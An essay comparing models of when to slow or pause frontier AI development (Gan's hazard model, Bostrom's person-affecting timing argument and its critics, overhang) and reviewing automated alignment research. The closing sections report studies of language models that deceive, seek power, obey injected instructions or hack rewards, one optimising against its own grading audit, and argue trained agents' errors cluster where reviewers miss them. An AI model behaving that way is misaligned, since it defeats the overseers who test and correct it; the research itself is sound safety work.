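Gan took the distinction between state and step hazard from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his baseline, the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. With that split, S grows by 0.086 a month. Each month's growth cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, so halving it takes about eight months.

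The cumulative hazard H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the baseline, H is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance of catastrophe.

At full speed, the hazard grows much faster than safety research can reduce it. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 by month 18, even though safety research has removed almost 80% of the 5.6 that the final model would otherwise have posed. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Gan also considers limiting the hazard to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Bringing even the final model's state hazard down to that limit takes 4.05 units of S. Researchers would need 47 months to produce them at the usual rate, and at least 17 months if the developer gave them all its compute.

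Extra compute helps so little because half of safety learning in the baseline is assumed to need no dedicated compute (a lab learns something just by studying the AI systems it has deployed), and the other half is assumed to grow with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5% to 100% therefore makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. The claim that safety takes calendar time enters the model through these assumptions, and someone who thinks safety research would speed up almost in proportion to its compute should reject them.

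Slowing down is not automatically safer in this model. For a small gain in capability dF, the hazard is

[h(F)/speed + k(F)] × e^(−S) × dF.

If the developer halves its speed, it spends twice as long at that level, so the state hazard doubles for a given S. The step hazard stays the same for a given S, because the developer gains the same capability either way. But S is higher because researchers have had longer to learn, and this reduces both hazards, so the total can go up or down.

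### When one more month is worthwhile

The simplest case is a pause, in which the developer stops improving its models for a month and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. Let m be the safety knowledge that researchers gain in a month, A the cumulative hazard still ahead when the pause begins, and w = h(F) × e^(−S) the hazard of standing still. The pause adds no step hazard, because capability isn't rising.

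The extra month of exposure adds about w to the cumulative hazard. The extra knowledge multiplies all the remaining hazard by e^(−m), which is roughly 1 − m, so it removes about m × A. The net saving is

m × A − w,

and the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe when m × A is greater than w. In words, one more month is worthwhile if the rate of safety learning times the hazard still ahead exceeds the hazard of standing still.

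At the start of the baseline, m × A = 0.086 × 1.39 ≈ 0.119 and w is only 0.002, so the saving is about 0.12. The other columns below apply Gan's formulas to later dates.

| | Start | Month 12 | Month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard still ahead (A) | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Learning × hazard ahead (m × A) | 0.119 | 0.106 | 0.057 |
| Hazard of standing still (w) | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.183 |
| Net saving from a short pause, per month | 0.117 | 0.088 | −0.126 |
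| Chance of catastrophe with a one-month pause (75% without) | 72% | 73% | 78% |

For a pause of δ months, the exact saving is

[(1 − e^(−mδ))/m] × (m × A − w).

The term in square brackets is smaller than δ because each month of learning leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. For a twelve-month pause at the start, the term is 7.48. The pause therefore reduces H by 7.48 × 0.117 ≈ 0.875, from 1.39 to 0.51, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

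Gan built the 40% into the model, so the model's output isn't evidence that a year's pause nearly halves the risk. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that government limits on each company's risk would cut the probability from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that policy as a twelve-month pause and chose the learning rate of 0.086 to reproduce the 40%.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. If the developer also moves its capability-research compute to safety during that year, researchers learn 2.16 times as fast and the probability falls to 15%. A developer can also improve safety without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that takes compute from customers instead, which reduces the services they receive over the 18 months by 11.5%. Most of the extra safety research happens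 early, capabilities arrive on their original dates, and the probability falls from 75% to 51%. At that budget, also allowing cuts to capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point. The time argument therefore doesn't make slowing down the only remedy, or always the first one to try.

The premise concerns small changes in the pace of progress rather than a complete stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which is mainly about racing labs, calculates the effect of such changes. At full speed, each month of delay from a slightly lower research share lowers the cumulative hazard, H, by 0.083. Moving one more percentage point of compute from customers to capability research brings the endpoint forward by 0.11 months, which raises H by about 0.009 and the probability of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. In this scenario, faster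 capabilities progress is therefore harmful at the margin, though a modest change has a small effect.

### When waiting raises the risk

By month 17, an extra month would increase the hazard on balance instead of reducing it, because only a month of development remains and the developer already has a very dangerous model. What is learned in the extra month would remove 0.057 from the hazard ahead, but spending that month with the model would add 0.183. Moving the capability-research compute to safety would raise the benefit only to about 0.12. Gan puts the break-even date at month 15.9 with the usual amount of safety research, and at month 16.7 with the extra compute.

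This reversal depends heavily on two assumptions. First, Gan assumes that the danger ends when capability reaches 1, for example because an AI at that level, if still under human control, can help align its successors. If danger continues afterwards, safety knowledge gained at month 17 keeps protecting people, and A is larger than 0.66. The pause becomes worthwhile once A exceeds about 2.1, which corresponds to an 88% chance of catastrophe from that point on. Second, Gan assumes that state hazard makes up half of the danger at full speed. If it made up less than about 16%, with the total unchanged, a pause at month 17 would lower the risk. Anyone who thinks the main danger lies in training new models, rather than in keeping existing ones, should therefore favour late pauses much more.

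The saving also becomes negative if researchers learn nothing from safety research, because m is then 0 and the saving is −w no matter when the pause happens. A steady slowdown also raises the risk in that case. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of compute and stretches the 18 months to 30. If researchers learn nothing in that time, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. He proves that this kind of slowdown also raises the risk if researchers learn slowly enough, provided there is some state hazard.

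One exception is a pause at the start. Compute keeps growing during a real pause, so a developer that stops for a year resumes with four times as much and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. Gan finds that, even with no safety learning, such a pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability. The benefit also depends on step hazard growing only in proportion to speed. If it grows more steeply, the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit, which is the usual worry about an overhang.

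Finally, waiting always loses if state hazard is the same at every level of capability and there is no step hazard. This case, which Gan gives in the paper on racing, is worth following through. If h is constant and development takes T months, then

H = h × (1 − e^(−mT))/m,

which rises with T. Researchers learn at the same rate whatever the developer does, and the current model is exactly as dangerous as the next one, so the developer gains nothing by reaching the next one later. Slowing down only postpones the end of the danger. (If the danger never ended, speed would make no difference.) Faster capabilities progress is good in this case even though safety research works perfectly well, because danger doesn't rise with capability.

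More realistically, stronger models might make safety research more productive, which would favour pausing later. Gan tried letting that productivity triple over the period, but the best time to start a year-long pause was still the very beginning. When he also assumed that half of early safety knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the best starting date moved to month 9.2. Pausing then cut the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at once, so starting immediately would have been only slightly less effective.

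### How much depends on judgement

Gan's papers are preprints, and he states that their numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the 40% are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan himself assumed the equal split between state and step hazard, the concentration of danger near the end, and the weak returns to safety compute. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all of its output.

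The 75% is much higher than many other figures. Gan mentions forecasters who gave 25% for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. A lower figure shrinks A and w in the same proportion, so m × A exceeds w on the same dates and the sign of the result doesn't change. If the probability at full speed were 5%, a year's pause at the start would cut it to about 1.9%. This benefit is far smaller, but it still easily passes Carlsmith's test of 0.1 points a year.

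The learning rate, m, is a bigger unknown, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. But with the danger at full speed held fixed, a pause at the start lowers the risk as long as m is above w/A, or about 0.0017 a month, which is roughly a fiftieth of the rate Gan used. The threshold is this low because the first model is nearly harmless and almost all the danger lies ahead. Someone who believes the same about today's AI systems has a good reason to want more time now, even with a low opinion of safety research. That reason is much weaker for anyone who thinks today's systems are already close to the most dangerous ones we will ever build.

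The pause formula gives no date for resuming development, because A and w shrink at the same rate while researchers learn. If the first month of the pause is worthwhile, so is the hundredth, though the benefit keeps getting smaller. Including Carlsmith's background risk gives the pause an end date. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the developer should resume after about seven years when the initial probability of catastrophe is 75%, and after a little under four when it is 5%. Both figures assume that researchers keep learning at the same rate from the same frozen models. Carlsmith expects the easiest discoveries to come first, and if he is right, the pause should be shorter.

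## What people alive today gain from faster progress

Under Carlsmith's test, a year of delay adds about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk from causes other than AI. His main calculation leaves out the people who die of cancer, heart disease or old age during that year. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, delaying it would mean that people die who could have been saved, and faster capabilities progress could do good even while it raised the chance of catastrophe.

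Bostrom (2026) develops this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, and sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. He rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because not building it isn't safe either. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but the disease certainly will later, and the patient has to decide whether to have the operation and how long to wait for a better surgeon.

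### When launching lengthens life

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. A launch kills everyone with probability x. If it succeeds, people live longer and perhaps better. Launching raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people alive today if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

- m₀ is a person's chance of dying each year without superintelligence. Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years, so m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%.
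- m₁ is the same yearly chance after a successful launch.
- q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch.

Someone with a constant yearly chance m of dying can expect to live another 1/m years. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth q₀/m₀, and the gamble is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. The formula gives the risk at which the two are equal.

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If they would otherwise live another 40 years, and their quality of life stayed the same, the highest risk of death worth accepting would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence only extended remaining life to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would be 67% if those 60 years were also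 twice as good.

The 97% limit assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit drops to 44%. Bostrom wrote in a LessWrong discussion that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

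### How long to wait

The patient can also postpone the operation. In Bostrom's next model, safety research cuts the risk of a launch by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The safety gained by waiting a little longer outweighs the deaths during the wait only above that level. The waits in the table are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from the formula.

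| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year, because researchers soon finish most of the work. If the risk falls by 1% a year, there is no point in waiting, because people die faster than launching gets safer. Someone who takes this view and thinks safety research makes very slow progress should therefore want superintelligence sooner, unless the starting risk is very high.

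The length of life after a launch hardly affects these results once it is far above 40 years. If it rises from 1,400 years to a million, the wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year shrinks from 8.1 months to about five. One LessWrong commenter had suspected that the 1,400-year figure drove the results, and that a million years would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases.

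The 2.5% matters much more. It gives the right average life expectancy, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today will die decades from now. The actual death rate is about 0.75% a year, so a short delay costs roughly a third as many lives as the model implies. With 0.75% in the formula and risk falling by 10% a year, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk is about 6%, compared with 19% in the table. A world that started at 20% would then wait several years instead of eight months. (An exact figure would need the ages of everyone alive, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it gets older.)

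When Bostrom discounts the future at 3% a year, the gain from launching shrinks and the best wait in the same case grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the same discounting changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. If life after a launch would also be twice as good, an immediate launch is best in both cases. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life makes the best waits 1.1 and 4.4 years. Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, which seems wise given how much an ordinary discount rate can change them.

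The best launch date also differs between people. Old, ill or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait than young, comfortable people. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour an earlier launch.

All of this depends on superintelligence being the main hope for much longer lives. Bostrom allows that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could push back the best date for superintelligence by decades. If people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, society could spend 50 years on safety with fewer deaths than occur in ten years at current rates. A LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such treatments are. Others raised cryonics, the preservation of bodies for later revival. Bostrom agreed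 that progress on either the treatments or cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the optimal timeline, but noted that few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow.

### Fast development and slow deployment

Nobody can launch AGI today, so Bostrom also separates the time until it exists from any pause between its arrival and wide deployment. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work, then slow down as they run out of easier problems.

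In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years by default, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. After that, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% from then on. If an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months. The best pause is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50% and three years for 80%.

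The results are more striking when people can also shorten the first five years. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Even with a starting risk of 50%, the best launch date is 11 months before AGI would otherwise have existed. The launch comes later than AGI's default arrival only at higher risks, and is three years later when the starting risk is 80%. Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sums up this advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it.

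Bostrom's advice separates capabilities progress from deployment, which people who accept the premise usually treat together. In many of his scenarios, speeding up the research that leads to AGI is good because the months when safety work is most productive come sooner, but rushing from a finished AGI to its deployment is usually bad. A lab that advanced the frontier quickly and then held back its best system would be following his advice, although Soares would have asked it to stop.

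This result depends mostly on two assumptions, one of which is that the system is harmless until somebody launches it. In Gan's hazard model, danger builds up for as long as a powerful model exists, so a pause near the end can raise the risk. Bostrom partly allows for this by doubling the ordinary death rate once AGI exists, since near-AGI systems might spread bioweapons or provoke a war. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80%, the doubling shortens the best pause from 3 years to 1.3.

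The other assumption is that someone will be able and willing to pause at the right moment. A LessWrong commenter compared the strategy to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one where the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who leads now, and that any lead is a few months. Government bans could last longer, but they might move the work to the military or to less cooperative countries, or never end. He does not endorse any particular policy, and he stresses that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

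A fixed pause also can't be adjusted to what developers learn during it. When Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests, the best plan is to launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so the tests help only if developers act on the results. With complete initial uncertainty about how dangerous the system is, tests lengthen the average pause in the five-year scenario from 1.5 years to three and lower the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly increase the risk.

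### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom is better known for arguments that favour delay. As he now summarises it, his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they lower existential risk, because the future could be so large. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would waste a billionth of that time, while one percentage point of extinction risk would put a hundredth of it at stake. Removing that risk would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

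On the person-affecting view, when the risk is already low, reducing it by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about five months at the death rate Bostrom uses, or a year and a half at the actual rate. The two views therefore differ by a factor of millions on how long a delay the same gain in safety justifies, even for people who agree on every fact about AI.

The two views can still agree about a particular delay. In Gan's model, if the probability of catastrophe is 5% at full speed, a year's pause at the start cuts it to about 1.9%. That is a reduction of 3.1 percentage points, and in Bostrom's person-affecting model a year's wait is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 2.3 points. However, Gan's catastrophe is a loss of human control, which might not kill everyone, and in that case people alive today would gain less from the pause. The choice of view matters most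 when safety progress is slow, or when a long delay would remove only a little risk.

Philosophers have not settled which view is right. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes intuitions on both sides. Future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make present lives valuable, so it is odd to ignore them. But if nobody creates a particular happy person, no existing person is worse off, so it is hard to say who has been harmed.

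Many people probably hold something in between, and even a small concern for future generations can overturn the advice to hurry. A LessWrong commenter used a method they called crude to estimate what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, they could wait nearly 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to 6%.

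### What the critics objected to

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed that Bostrom, a leading theorist of existential risk, had published a case for haste. In a 2016 book, Häggström had already worried that politicians might take literally a claim from Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk. The claim was that cutting the risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives, roughly the number of people who die in 19 months. Häggström thinks the same worry applies even more strongly to the new paper.

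Häggström objects partly because the models measure the length and quality of life but omit people's preferences about the world they leave behind. He himself cares about future generations. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent "shockingly elitist".

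Bostrom had already answered a similar objection from a LessWrong commenter, who said that his surgery analogy ignored the patient's own preferences. He replied that a patient may have the final say and still want somebody to analyse the tradeoffs, and that the same analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand for consent, since a group that launched superintelligence based on the calculation would be imposing its decision on people who had never agreed to it.

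Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that people should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a view Bostrom doesn't necessarily hold. Bostrom told LessWrong readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that its implications are worth knowing because it could be one component of a more complex position. He pointed out that he had earlier worked out the implications of the impersonal view too. Still, the abstract and conclusion state the surgery analogy as a fact about superintelligence, and someone skimming could easily miss that it presupposes the person-affecting view.

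Another commenter argued that a person-affecting view implies every previous generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already act on an even narrower basis, since they care little about distant future people or about foreigners alive today. The commenter replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. Bostrom has a point about government spending, but the commenter's last argument seems right, and the models depend on that indifference.

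An uncomfortable objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter pointed out that the simple model then makes a 97% chance of killing everyone equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are equal. Some people also object to the second option because its outcomes are unequal. His reply explains why the second option is worse in some respects, but the first still carries a 97% risk of human extinction.

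Several commenters thought Bostrom had left out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including them would lower the acceptable risk on both his person-affecting view and the impersonal view. Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which raises the acceptable risk on the person-affecting view. This makes less difference on the impersonal view, where a permanent loss of humanity's prospects is a catastrophe even if everyone survives.

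### AI as protection against other dangers

Faster AI progress could also benefit future people if superintelligence reduced the risk from pandemics, war and other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others, and tends to raise it otherwise. By Carlsmith's test, though, whether to delay depends on how fast the AI risk is falling rather than how high it is.

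Economists have asked the broader question of whether faster growth makes humanity safer. Bostrom summarises two of their models. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", when it can already build technologies that could wipe it out but cannot yet afford much protection against them. Faster growth can shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk in the near term.

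For example, suppose a society faces a 0.5% risk of extinction each year and will be rich enough to eliminate it in 100 years. Its total risk is 39%. If growth doubles, shortening the dangerous period to 50 years, the total falls to 22%. Even if faster growth pushed the yearly risk up to 0.8%, the total would be 33%. Faster growth would raise the total risk only if it pushed the yearly risk above 1%.

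Aschenbrenner's result depends on people buying much more safety as they get richer, an idea that comes from earlier economic work on health spending. A tenth pair of shoes adds little to a rich person's life, but another year of life is still worth a great deal, so rich societies spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Applying this to AI also requires that the extra money reach safety research while it can still help, and that the growth not come mainly from the dangerous technology itself. If AI drives the growth and each advance in AI brings its own step hazard, faster growth takes humanity through the same hazards with less time to prepare.

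In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The optimal time is extremely sensitive to how quickly extra consumption adds less to well-being as people get richer.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, and that the planner can stop at any time and keep the gains. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start. The planner should stop when that value reaches ten times, because 10% growth then only just makes up for a 1% risk of death.

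- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Humanity has a 33% chance of dying out, and survivors are 55 times richer.
- If every doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

The two cases have the same technology and dangers and differ only in the value of getting richer, which no measurement of AI systems could determine. Jones also assumes that the yearly risk is constant, which leaves out safety progress, so his planner has no reason to wait for a safer AI.

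Bostrom reports that in Jones's model the tolerable risk is much higher if the AI also reduces mortality. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption, so a possible cure for ageing is a much stronger reason to accept a large risk than the prospect of greater wealth.

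## How more capable models can help safety research

Jones's model leaves out safety progress, but researchers can make AI safer, and more capable AI may help them do it. If so, dS/dC is positive in the formula for the total effect of capabilities progress.

### Studying models that exist

Researchers could not study deception in language models until language models existed. Kaj Sotala (2022), in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, thought much of alignment research similarly depended on advances in capabilities. He had once worked on AI strategy but gave it up because every conclusion depended on guesses about what AGI would look like. He thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had since put alignment researchers in a better position. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, was studying language models because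 it expected the lessons to carry over to more dangerous systems. If deep learning had started later and then advanced faster, Redwood would have had less time for that work.

Sotala also pointed to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time that made up confident nonsense when it didn't know an answer. This is a mild form of deception, and customers dislike it, so even engineers with no interest in existential risk have a reason to fix it. Sotala hoped that many small lessons of this kind would eventually add up, though he didn't expect any great insight from InstructGPT itself.

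A commenter objected that most capabilities research teaches very little about how AI works. An engineer who tries a new engine and finds that it runs better than expected has learned one fact, but needs sensors inside the engine to find out why. Sotala replied that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet. Both points seem right, and together they imply that a new model helps safety only as far as people study it. As Soares argued, people can study the models they already have without building the next one.

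In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes argued against hastening AGI for the sake of safety research. He accepted that some safety work, which he called endgame safety, has to wait until AGI is almost here, since nobody can check its source code for bugs before somebody writes it. But he argued that the endgame will come anyway, and compared hastening it to having every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then go back to work. They would still do the endgame work, but would lose all the work they could have done earlier.

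He also expected the late work to go badly. Researchers would be rushed, because someone less careful might deploy AGI first. He agreed with Soares that extra people can't replace the years that conceptual research needs, and added that building tools or persuading a whole field of a counterintuitive idea can take years. Researchers could see a failure without knowing how to fix it. A hasty patch might only teach a deceptive model to avoid getting caught, and if the real fix was to start again with a different design, there would be no time.

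One reader complained that Byrnes was attacking a view that hardly anyone held. Sotala had argued that starting the endgame earlier would make it last longer, not that reaching it early was good in itself. Byrnes then added a passage on this version of the argument, which he called "quite fragile". The complaint was fair, because the comparison with hibernation works only if the endgame lasts equally long whenever it begins. If hurrying makes it longer, researchers exchange early years for late ones, and whether that helps depends on how valuable each is.

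A commenter on Sotala's post illustrated the tradeoff with made-up numbers. Researchers could have ten more years, with the kind of AI that leads to AGI available only in the last two, or six years with it available throughout. The second option is better if a year with that kind of AI is worth more than two years without it, but nobody has measured that ratio.

### Progress that returns as a jump

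Sotala's claim that hurrying lengthens the endgame depends on overhang. Cheaper chips and advances in related sciences during a pause may let capabilities research go faster afterwards and make up some of the lost time.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a capability level of 100, today's models are at 40, and companies improve them by 10 points a year. Dangerous AI then arrives in year 6. Now suppose everyone stops capabilities research for two years, then resumes at one of three speeds.

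| | Dangerous AI arrives | Remaining delay | Time before models reach 80 | Time from 80 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Year 6 | | 48 months | 24 months |
| Pause, then 10 points a year | Year 8 | 2 years | 72 months | 24 months |
| Pause, then 12 points a year | Year 7 | 1 year | 64 months | 20 months |
| Pause, then 15 points a year | Year 6 | None | 56 months | 16 months |

At 10 points a year there is no catch-up, so the whole delay remains and researchers lose no time with the strongest models. At 12 points a year, catch-up undoes half of the delay. Researchers gain 16 early months and lose 4 late ones, so the pause still helps them unless a late month is worth more than four early ones. At 15 points a year, catch-up undoes the whole delay. Researchers then gain eight early months and lose eight late ones, which leaves them worse off if stronger models are better to study.

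In general, if T years of progress remain and a pause lasts d years, later progress must be T/(T − d) times as fast to undo the delay completely. Here that is 6/4, or 1.5. If twenty years remained, a speed-up of 11% would undo the same two-year pause, but if three years remained, progress would have to be three times as fast. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against early pauses than against late ones.

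How much catch-up to expect depends on what limits progress. In Gan's model, growing compute drives the catch-up, but Byrnes thought the world already had more than enough hardware for AGI and lacked only the right algorithms. If he is right, more chips won't speed up the final stage of development much, and later progress won't make up most of a delay in capabilities research. A commenter on Sotala's post similarly expected only small bottlenecks besides algorithms, such as software tools that would take a few months now but a few weeks in a decade.

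Byrnes also pointed out that the argument requires people to guess which bottleneck will come last. Sotala had listed better neuroscience among the things that would shorten a later endgame, but someone who wanted the endgame to start sooner could just as well call for more neuroscience now. This is a good objection to using an overhang as a reason to speed up research. It is a weaker objection to a pause that covers buying chips as well as training models, since less potential would then accumulate.

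### Letting AI do the research

AI systems can also do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train bad behaviour out of small open models. They first called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the newer, narrower title describes it better.

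Chen and colleagues picked ten failures that public benchmarks already measure: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted the result to a separate program for scoring. It could then see the score, read about other agents' attempts and try again. The rules barred agents from using benchmark questions or copying the answers of a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

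For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new result − old result)/(perfect result − old result).

Raising a result from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 90% of one gap and none of another scores zero. This makes it hard for an agent to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one test.

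According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years' experience and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

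Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, which makes it look better than it is. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid a researcher, so this would be useful even if the agents' ideas were no better than human ones.

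*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which agents also outperformed human researchers, on the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Chen and colleagues tried something similar in practice by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the improved model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI can help align the next, but Sonnet had optimised its method against the same audit used to grade the result, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

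### Why capabilities research may speed up first

All of these experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research has no such score. A capabilities researcher can usually train a model and run a benchmark to see whether it improved. An alignment researcher ultimately wants to know whether a powerful system would do something catastrophic if it had the chance. Testing that directly would be unsafe, so the researcher has to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

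Bowkis and colleagues think automated safety research could go wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Developers train agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, all three miss it 10% of the time, and a safety report that treats them as independent understates that risk a hundredfold. Human researchers also share blind spots, but they haven't all learned from the same material.

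In one published forecast, AI makes most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The forecaster rated five areas of each kind on seven factors and combined the ratings into a score for how readily AI could speed up each area. Capabilities areas averaged 6.45 out of 10 and safety areas 5.21. Almost all of the gap comes from how easily researchers can check their results. If both kinds of research had the same average rating on that factor, the gap would shrink from 1.24 points to about 0.06. The ratings and weights are rough judgements made in about a week, so the exact scores mean little, but they do show that any dispute over the forecast should focus on how easily researchers can check their results.

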